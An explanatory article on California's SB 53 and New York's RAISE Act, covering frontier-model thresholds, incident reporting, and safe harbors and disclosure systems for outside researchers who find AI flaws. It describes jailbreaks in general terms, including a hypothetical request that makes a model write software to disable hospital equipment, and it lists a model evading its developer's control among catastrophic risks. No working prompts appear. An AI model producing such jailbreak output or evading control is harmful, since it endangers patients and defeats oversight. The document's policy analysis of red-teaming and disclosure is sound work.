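# Incident reporting and third-party evaluation in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

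## What do these laws regulate, and where did they come from?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) are state laws governing the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Both laws require the largest of these companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and require developers to report certain serious incidents to a state office. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum paper *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Illinois has enacted a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers alongside the other two.

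SB 53 draws on a report that a group of experts wrote at the request of California's governor, and the final version of the RAISE Act draws on it indirectly. The experts started from the premise that developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, but still don't fully understand them. Among other things, they proposed that government collect reports of harm from AI and that outside researchers be free to test models without fear of punishment. How much of their advice on reporting harms and flaws became a legal duty depends in good part on a few definitions in the laws.

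### Which models and which companies

"Frontier" is a loose industry term for the most capable models at a given time. Lawmakers needed a criterion that companies could check, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. The enacted text of SB 53, available as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This includes the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, but not a program that only reads chest X-rays.

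An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by twenty-six zeros. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on refining the model has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, which exceeds the threshold.

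Training compute is a crude proxy for danger. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that most risks vary continuously while a threshold is binary, and that a threshold has to rest on what people can measure. The European Union set its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. California's legislators conceded in SB 53's opening findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but kept the power to change the definitions for themselves.

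SB 53 defines two classes of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun training a model and intends to use enough computing power to make it one. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A start-up with $40 million in revenue could be a frontier developer but not a large one, unless a company that controlled it had enough revenue to bring the total above $500 million.

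A developer's duties depend on its class. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, including details such as the model's release date and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must summarize the results of those assessments when they release a model.

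"Catastrophic risk" is itself a defined term, and a narrow one. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
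- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers only harm from a single incident, so it would exclude the harm from a model that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people one at a time, however large the total. Lawmakers also excluded risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

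The final text of the RAISE Act, which the New York State Legislature passed in March 2026, repeats these definitions almost word for word, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. For most purposes, a company therefore falls into the same class under both laws. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

### Harms, flaws and the people who find them

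An adverse event is a harm or other unwanted outcome that occurs when people use a system, and that someone reports so that others can learn from it. The term comes from medicine, where doctors and patients report bad reactions to vaccines or drugs. In transport, the usual term is "incident". A flaw is a weakness in a model or its safeguards that could lead to harm, whether or not it has. One common flaw is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent.

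Suppose that in March a researcher finds an oddly worded request that makes a model write software for disabling hospital equipment. The researcher saves the answer but doesn't run the software or tell anyone. The model has a flaw, but no adverse event has occurred. In June a criminal finds the same request and runs the resulting program against a hospital, and patients die. This is an adverse event, although the request and the flaw are the same as in March and only the consequences differ.

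A reporting rule triggered by harm would produce the first report in June, after the deaths, while a rule triggered by flaws could produce one in March, when the developer still has time to repair the safeguard. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that jailbreaks written for one language model often work on many others, so the earlier report could also help other companies. But flaws are far more common than disasters, and an office that received a report of every flaw might struggle to pick out the ones that matter.

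Some cases fall between the two. If the criminal's program had failed because the hospital happened to have replaced its equipment, nobody would have been hurt, but something unwanted would clearly have happened outside a test. The experts' idea of an adverse event seems broad enough to include this case, since it covers "unintended/detrimental outcomes" as well as realized harm. The duty in SB 53 applies to a narrower legal category, the critical safety incident, which consists mostly of events in which harm has already happened.

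Evaluations also differ in who conducts them. In a first-party evaluation, the developer's own staff test the model. In a second-party evaluation, the developer pays an outside firm or individual to test it. In a third-party evaluation, the testers are neither employed nor contracted by the developer. They might be a university group or a hobbyist with an ordinary account. Bommasani and colleagues draw this distinction because they think commercial ties make risk assessments less trustworthy, and because thousands of people outside the companies are willing to test models, far more than any developer could hire.

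The statutes use the words more loosely. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it uses "third parties" to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far "third-party evaluators" were involved in assessing a new model. The law defines neither phrase, and a paid contractor would seem to satisfy both. Under both SB 53 and the final RAISE text, giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a developer can have outsiders test a model before release without yet having to publish a transparency report.

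An audit is an independent check of whether a developer follows its own safety rules or the law, unlike an evaluation, which examines the model itself. A researcher safe harbor is a promise or law that protects people from being sued or losing their accounts for testing a model's safety in good faith.

### From the SB 1047 veto to two statutes

The history of these laws begins with SB 1047, a failed bill that State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco carried in 2024. It applied to models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, describes what SB 1047 would have done. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut the whole system down, and to hire an outside auditor to check their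 compliance. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and created a state board to oversee these rules. If a model caused deaths or certain other harms, penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 percent for a repeat offense.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an empirical study of where the technology was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

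Newsom commissioned that study the same day. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) lists three people who would help lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The three went on to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Newsom also expanded the work of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which was already studying how generative AI might affect the state's energy infrastructure, to cover water and communications. A year later, lawmakers chose the same office to receive incident reports under SB 53.

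The working group released a draft on 18 March 2025, gathered comments, and published the final report on 17 June. The group took no position on any particular bill. It set out principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that government should use what developers know about their own models while ensuring others can check it.

Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, two months before the draft report appeared (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The bill already contained protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener announced amendments that added public safety protocols and mandatory incident reports, and credited the working group for them (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Legislature gave the bill final approval on 13 September, and Newsom signed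 it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor.

The governor's first objection to SB 1047 would seem to apply to SB 53 as well, since the new law keeps the 10^26 threshold and puts its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. But SB 53 imposes a lighter burden. SB 1047 would have stopped some models from reaching the public, while SB 53 requires companies to describe what they do about catastrophic risk and to follow what they have described, without prescribing how safe a model must be. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection call this a "very light-touch approach". They describe the bill both as seeking to implement the working group's recommendations and, more accurately, as incorporating some of them.

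New York's RAISE bill had a separate origin. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that the bill passed both houses on 12 June 2025. That was five days before the working group published its final text. The June 2025 bill covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). This threshold was based on spending, as in SB 1047, and not on revenue.

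Governor Kathy Hochul did not receive the bill until December and signed it on the 19th, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. She signed it on the understanding that most of it would change through a chapter amendment, a customary practice in New York. Each bill the governor signs becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. A governor who wants a bill altered can sign it once legislative leaders have agreed to pass a second bill amending the new chapter. This avoids a veto and gives the sponsors their law, but the public has to wait some months to see what the law will require.

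The second bill replaced the first almost entirely. Hochul had proposed rewriting the act in the exact words of SB 53, and legislators then negotiated to restore some stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the article that Hochul had signed in December and replaced it with one that starts on 1 January 2027. Counsel Stack's legal database entry, *§ 1424 — Scope* (2026), lists an effective date of 19 March 2026 for the old article, so it seems to have been formally in force for eight days.

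As a result, "the RAISE Act" can mean the bill of June 2025 or the final text of 2026, which differ considerably, and commentary from 2025 often describes the earlier, superseded version. Developers are already preparing for the final text. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has opened registration for large frontier developers, who have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

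## What did California's expert group recommend on adverse-event reporting?

The working group wanted government to collect reports of harm so that officials could learn what was going wrong in practice. Bommasani and colleagues reasoned that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every serious harm. The group saw reporting mainly as a source of evidence that could help officials warn users, develop good practices and decide what to regulate later. Collecting reports would not necessarily subject companies to further rules.

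Three Stanford researchers who contributed to the report, Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho, developed the proposal further that year. They made a short case for it in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a longer paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares 11 existing reporting systems and gives fuller reasons for several of the group's recommendations. This later work helps explain the group's thinking, but it offers little independent support because some of the same people wrote it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) provides a more independent check by reviewing incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries.

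### Four design choices

According to the group, anyone who sets up a reporting system must decide which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on a frontier model, and the assistant tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose. The patient spends a week in hospital and recovers.

Whether an incident should be reported depends on how the reporting system defines an adverse event. The expert group would define events by their outcomes, but a system might count any injury or only deaths. In a medical case, a report could include the model's version, the conversation and the patient's condition. The system's designers also have to choose a report format and decide whether to keep the reporter's name secret.

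A model's developer may never hear of a mistake that a patient and a pharmacy know about immediately. Reporting systems usually require businesses to report but make it optional for the public. Opening a system to more people brings in more information, but also more unreliable reports for staff to check. Reports might go to regulators, agencies without enforcement powers, other companies or the public, and some recipients might see only summaries.

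Gailmard and colleagues later added two more choices: the reporting deadline, and the penalties and legal protections that induce people to comply. The working group proposed neither a deadline nor a penalty.

### Aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity

The group drew on several existing systems, each of which handles the four choices differently. NASA runs one of them, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and other aviation workers use it to file confidential reports of safety incidents, including near misses. Gailmard and colleagues note that reporters get a shield from civil liability and immunity from FAA enforcement, including suspension of their certificates. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway and corrects the mistake in time can therefore report it without risking their career. The group cited ASRS as an example of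 how confidentiality and legal protection encourage people to report.

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies run jointly, collects reports of possible side effects after vaccination. It is perhaps the closest parallel to a reporting system for chatbots, since huge numbers of people use both products and the rarer effects may not appear in tests. But a report to VAERS shows only that something happened after a vaccination, and the number of reports is hard to interpret unless you know how many people had the vaccine. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for AI. Forty reports of dangerous medical advice would be far more worrying for a model that had answered ten thousand medical questions than for one that had answered a billion. Officials would need usage figures as well as reports, and at present the companies hold most of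 those figures.

For cyber incidents, the group looked to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under a 2022 law, certain organizations in 16 critical sectors, such as energy and finance, must report significant incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Others affected may report voluntarily. The group also pointed to CISA's programs for passing warnings between government and industry.

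Bommasani and colleagues were premature in presenting CISA's portal as a successful example of a system that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Gailmard and colleagues list the mandatory part as still "in process" in their comparison, because CISA had not yet issued the final rule needed to implement it. The other example, the Food and Drug Administration's program for medical devices, is a better precedent. Manufacturers, importers and facilities that use the devices must report to it, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

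### Expected benefits and difficulties

Among other benefits, the group expected officials to discover harms nobody had anticipated. A rule that covered material harm to life, property or financial interests would include the pharmacy error even if its drafters had never thought about AI and dosages. The difficulty is defining an event broadly enough to include surprises without attracting so many reports that they obscure the serious ones. The group cited comments to CISA on this problem from trade associations for banks, electric utilities and telephone companies, among others. These associations know what reporting involves, but they have an interest in keeping their members' duties narrow.

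The group also expected reporting to prevent accidents, because a company that learned of a problem early could fix it, and pooled reports might reveal a weakness that several systems shared. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that there was evidence that reporting systems prevent costly incidents and recalls, but cited no source. Gailmard and colleagues offer some evidence, though not all of it concerns reports of harm. For example, they describe a CISA pilot program that warned more than 7,600 organizations of vulnerabilities and led to over 3 million vulnerabilities being fixed, but CISA looked for these itself rather than relying on reports of damage.

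Another of their cases is RADAR, a partnership of academics and regulators founded in 1998 to investigate adverse drug reactions. It found dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that both clinical trials and passive surveillance had missed, which led to official warnings and label changes. RADAR seems to be good evidence for investigating individual cases closely, but it is weaker evidence for a system that waits for reports to arrive.

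The third benefit the group expected was better coordination. If every developer used the same form, government and industry could spot patterns together and quickly alert whoever was able to act. The group supported this more with argument than with evidence, although reports do seem hard to compare without some common format.

The group expected reporting to cost less than other kinds of regulation. Companies file reports only when something happens, minor events can require less paperwork, and the agency doesn't have to inspect anyone continuously. But someone has to read and investigate the reports, and the group named the state's capacity to do so as its second difficulty. It cited an estimate that CISA's mandatory reporting would cost billions of dollars over ten years, but judged that the benefits would probably be far greater. California's costs should be much lower because it would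 deal with far fewer companies. Stanford HAI suggested starting small and sharing the work with outside partners.

The third difficulty was underreporting. Bommasani and colleagues warned that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, and gave vaccine reactions as an example. They cited a 2016 review by Chantelle Bailey and colleagues, which is about reporting systems for adverse drug events in general. The warning may well hold for vaccines too, but the review supports that example only loosely.

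Compliance can also be high. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Bird strikes are easy to recognize, and pilots have no reason to be ashamed of them. The working group similarly said that reporting works best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce. It thought that a safe harbor or some other incentive might be necessary where a company would be better off keeping quiet. Companies also have to be able to notice the event, which for a developer means monitoring how people use its model.

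### The four principles

One of the group's four principles was to share reports with agencies that have the relevant expertise. An office that specialized in AI might understand why the pharmacy assistant failed, but a health regulator would be better placed to judge the danger and deal with the pharmacy. The group would let the government keep reports confidential to protect companies' proprietary information. It also suggested letting agencies share anonymized findings with other developers, who might have the same problem without knowing it.

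Another principle was to start with a "tightly defined set of harms" and widen the criteria after reviewing the first reports. To illustrate why, suppose an office can investigate 20 reports a week. Under a narrow rule, it receives 10 reports a week, all serious, and investigates every one. Under a broad rule, it receives 2,000 a week, of which 15 are serious. If it picked 20 at random, it would investigate a serious one about once every seven weeks. Good sorting would help a lot, but a new office would have little experience of what to look for.

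Gailmard and colleagues would begin reporting with high-severity events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behavior that emerges in a model. They point to the Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel Initiative for monitoring medical products, which began with narrow criteria and expanded as its infrastructure matured.

Starting with narrow reporting criteria only makes sense if someone can widen them later. The group proposed frequent reviews and suggested that lawmakers consider giving agencies enough authority to expand the criteria themselves. As a precedent, it cited California's data breach law, which the Legislature has amended to cover more kinds of information, including biometric identifiers. Because the Legislature made those changes, the example shows that a reporting duty can grow but is little evidence of how well an agency would use the power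 to expand one.

The strategy also carries a risk that reviews may not correct, because staff who review reports will learn most about the kinds of harm they already ask for. The Greenlining Institute (2025), a racial-equity organization that commented on the draft, gave the example of a Black woman who gets bad advice from a mental health chatbot. A regulator would learn very little from her report alone, but a state database with many such reports might show that the model consistently served Black women badly, perhaps because of gaps in its training data. None of these events need be severe, so a system that began with severe events would miss the pattern. Gailmard and colleagues concede that a narrow start could direct scarce resources toward "more speculative harms", and say they don't mean to diminish existing risks such as bias.

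The group recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. Developers know the most about their models, while users see what happens when people rely on them. The group cited *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which proposed adding reports from citizens to the mandatory and voluntary ones. Wei and Heim also favor hearing from many kinds of people. They describe an emergency-room study in which staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also found some.

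Bommasani and colleagues also suggested that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it did sufficient testing before release and published a summary of the results. They didn't say how much testing would be sufficient. The exemption would reward testing, and might appeal to companies that would otherwise resist the duty to report. But it is hard to reconcile with the main argument for reporting, which is that tests can't reveal everything. If the developer in the pharmacy example had tested its model thoroughly and still missed the dosing error, the exemption would have removed its duty to report the kind of failure that the system was meant to find.

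The last principle was to rely on existing regulatory powers where possible. Newsom had already ordered state agencies in 2023 to examine whether their powers were adequate for AI. Many harms from AI fall under some regulator's authority whatever the technology involved. For example, federal agencies can already recall unsafe cars and medical devices. On this view, regulators often lack information about where the harm is occurring. If the reports revealed a harm that no agency could address, lawmakers would have evidence that a new power was needed.

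This principle partly conflicts with the hope that people will report voluntarily. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. A company will hesitate to disclose a mistake to an agency that can fine it. Aviation eases the problem by having pilots report to NASA, which doesn't police them, and by limiting how the FAA can penalize those who report. The working group recognized the value of such protections, but didn't say which of California's reports should carry them, or how to keep the office that studies the reports separate from the agencies that enforce the rules.

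### From the March draft to the June report

The draft drew more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and civil-society groups. The group summarized the comments without naming anyone, but some organizations published their letters. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, was optimistic about the emphasis on adverse events, and said researchers would need access to data on how people use AI to study the risks rigorously. ACT | The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, wanted adverse events reported promptly to oversight bodies that could investigate them. This suggests some industry support for the idea, although the association gave it only one line in a long list of general recommendations.

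Critics said the draft didn't precisely define terms such as "adverse event", "incident" and "harm", or describe the reporting process in detail. Some foresaw practical obstacles to a statewide database and costs for those who had to report. Others wanted more public participation and more use of existing efforts. Similarly, the Greenlining Institute argued in its letter that consumers must be able to report, and that companies should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, since they might not otherwise recognize an adverse event.

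In the June report, the group put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition to avoid too many reports. It also mentioned the immunity that ASRS offers and the risk of "reporting fatigue" if people had to send the same information to several places. It did not provide the definitions critics had asked for, specify which harms to start with, or set a severity threshold.

Those decisions were up to legislators, and the group didn't endorse any bill that would have settled them. When the final report came out, the California Senate had already passed SB 53, but the law firm Covington was still describing it as a whistleblower bill on its blog, Inside Global Tech.

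## What was proposed for outsiders who find flaws in AI models?

Officials learn from adverse event reports about harm that has already happened. The working group also wanted outsiders to look for flaws before anyone got hurt, and a section of its report covers the obstacles they face. The group proposed legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and a system for getting their findings to everyone who might need to act.

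These ideas came from a series of papers by researchers at MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other institutions, many of whom test AI models themselves. Some also worked on the California report. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, and Percy Liang, a senior advisor, co-wrote the 2024 paper that proposed the safe harbor. Ruth Appel, who helped write the report, was a lead author of a 2025 paper on flaw reporting. The group's support for these ideas is therefore not independent, but the papers are a good guide to what the group had in mind.

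### Why developers' own tests are not enough

Bommasani and colleagues argued that requiring developers to disclose what they know has limited value because that knowledge is incomplete. They valued outside testers for their numbers, independence and diversity. AI companies employ people from a fairly narrow range of places and backgrounds, who may not think to check for problems that mostly affect people unlike themselves.

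*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outsiders found in models already in public use. One team found weaknesses involving languages with little training text, which people testing mainly in English could easily miss. Others found ways to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the developer's own service. The list can't show how many of these flaws the developers had already found privately, but the developers had evidently not fixed them.

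The group also hoped that outside checks would start a "race to the top", in which companies competed on safety because customers and the press could see which ones were doing too little. That would only work if outsiders were free to publish bad results.

### How terms of service deter testing

Anyone can use most of the major models, so the group saw permission as a bigger obstacle than access. To find out whether a chatbot will write malicious software, a researcher has to ask it to. Developers' usage policies generally forbid such requests whatever the motive, and a developer can close the researcher's account or sue in response.

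Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but described one case. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator could closely imitate copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation.

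A suspension can disrupt a researcher's other projects if they need the same account. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers chose milder topics to stay out of trouble, or shared their findings only with a few personal contacts. The team drew this evidence from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledged that the sample left out anyone the rules had deterred altogether, and that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. It is therefore hard to say how much research the threat of suspension prevented, though the threat was real.

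Academics had published plenty of work on jailbreaks, but Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that much of it came from laboratories with direct connections to the companies. They thought thousands of researchers without such connections might be unwilling to take the risk.

Several companies protected outsiders who looked for conventional security holes, such as a way into other people's accounts, but most of these protections did not cover jailbreaks or harmful answers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven leading developers and found that none fully protected third-party research. OpenAI came closer than most because it had extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper.

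### The safe harbor

In a similar dispute over computer security, some companies had threatened or sued researchers who found holes in their products, but many eventually published rules for outside testers and promised not to sue those who followed them. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The working group wanted comparable protection for people who test AI.

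Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbors for researchers, one legal and one technical. Under the legal one, a developer would agree not to sue good-faith researchers. It would waive claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, and under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on bypassing technical locks. Under the technical one, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts. Researchers would need both, since a company can close an account without going to court.

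In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected that this gave companies a way to stifle research they disliked, and wanted researchers to be able to defend their conduct in court.

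A company can promise not to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. This matters most for sexual images of children, because generating them may be a crime even for someone who is only testing a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues thought governments might need to pass laws to protect that kind of testing.

In March 2024 the researchers published an open letter asking companies to adopt both safe harbors voluntarily. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a post announcing the letter, stressed that the promises should cover research even when it exposed a company to criticism. More than 100 experts had signed by 7 March, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). The total later passed 350.

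The companies mostly didn't respond as the signatories had hoped. By June, Klyman and colleagues were asking Congress to act, and reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. A year later, the working group endorsed a safe harbor but didn't specify whether it should be voluntary or required by law. After some confusion over the draft, the group added a note that the safe harbor was meant to protect researchers, not AI developers.

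SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, had launched a voluntary safe harbor framework for AI research. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* presents the framework alongside the company's older statement for ordinary software. The ready-made text saves a developer some legal work but protects researchers only if the developer adopts it.

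### Whom to tell, and when

Researchers who have permission to test a model still need to know what to do with a dangerous finding. Bommasani and colleagues called for norms on which systems outsiders should test and how much notice developers should get before publication, but didn't propose a number of days. They thought researchers could publish general facts about a risk without much danger, especially if other models had already shown it, but should first report a specific flaw to the people able to fix it.

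The developer is often only one of the people who need to know about a flaw. Jailbreaks often transfer between models, so telling a single company would leave its competitors exposed. A flaw can also affect businesses earlier or later in the supply chain. The group gave the example of an image model that readily produces sexual images of children. Whoever supplied the training data should check it for real abuse images, and companies whose apps use the model should check whether their users can produce similar pictures.

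The group concluded that someone needed to build a system to route each finding to all the affected parties, and expected that the same system could carry adverse event reports. This seems sensible, since both kinds of report identify a model, describe what it did and may concern several companies. But they need somewhat different precautions, because a report of harm may contain a patient's medical details, while a flaw report may contain working instructions for an attack.

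### A standard report and a coordination center

In 2025, more than 30 researchers published a fuller plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Its lead author, Shayne Longpre of MIT, described existing practice as "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. People who found flaws tended to either email the developer and hear nothing more or post the flaws on social media.

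Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarizes the plan. Researchers would describe flaws on a standard form and follow rules of good conduct. Developers would run standing disclosure programs to receive these reports and offer the legal and technical safe harbors. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports between companies and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them.

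Members of the same team have since built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest had seven, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimated that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI is meant to replace these forms with a single one that has six required fields and up to 30 in all.

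FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The researcher who finds the hospital jailbreak in March would answer no, yes and no. If the last answer were yes, the form would direct the researcher to the proper authorities and would not accept the material, because possessing it can be illegal.

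The table shows what the rest of a thorough report might contain. It combines details that recipients said they needed with the main kinds of information that Longpre and colleagues looked for in existing forms.

| Information | Entry for the hospital jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Name and email address, or anonymous |
| System | Model, version and settings |
| Access and location | Developer's public website, used in California |
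| Description | An oddly worded request gets past the safeguard against malicious software |
| Steps to reproduce | The exact request, which worked in 14 of 20 attempts |
| Evidence | The saved answer, which the researcher has not run |
| Possible impact | Injury or death if hospital equipment fails |
| Who is affected | Patients, hospitals and perhaps users of other models |
| Publicity | Unpublished, with publication planned after 90 days |

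These details help the developer's staff decide how urgent the report is. The version number matters because a request that works on one version may fail on the next. If the researcher had already posted the jailbreak online, staff would need to act at once, but only two of the 12 systems included a question about public disclosure.

The researcher would then choose who should receive the report, starting from a list that FLARE-AI suggests. The list might include the model's developer, several competitors and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws since 1988. The developer would test the request and repair the safeguard while the competitors checked their own models. Under the working group's approach, the warning would also reach companies that had built hospital software on any of these models.

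If the researcher filed the report on 10 March, a 90-day confidentiality period would end on 8 June. The researcher could then publish an account of the flaw, and the coordination center's public record would show which developers had fixed it. Under this system, the developer would have had about three months to fix the flaw before the criminal found it in June, although a voluntary scheme would not have required it to do so.

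Only part of this process exists so far. When FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration in July 2026, it could deliver reports to just a few organizations. The following month, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both writers test models for jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that produced instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

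### Objections and replies

Several commenters on the working group's draft said third-party evaluation was an immature field without agreed standards. A safe harbor would let more people test models, but it wouldn't make their results reliable. Reliable results are hard to get partly because a language model can refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, so it isn't obvious when to call it flawed.

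Organizers of a 2024 event at the DEF CON hacking conference told participants what the model was supposed to do, required statistically valid evidence of each flaw and had an independent panel settle disputes, according to the FLARE-AI paper by Longpre and colleagues. This suggests that outsiders can meet a reasonable standard, at least when someone sets one in advance. It is less clear who would set that standard for thousands of researchers testing dozens of products.

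Companies also need to agree on which flaws are serious. Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) noted that many reports concerned tricks too obscure to be used widely, such as a hard-to-guess series of questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reputational incentive to rate them as less severe. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. The scale published so far covers only cyberattacks.

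Publishing a working jailbreak can also help criminals, because someone who could never have found it may be able to copy it. Klyman and colleagues replied that foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway, and claimed that safety testing adds no risk, which goes too far. The working group's approach of first notifying those who can fix a flaw is a better answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more cautious still. They would let researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms after the fix, but keep the full prompts secret.

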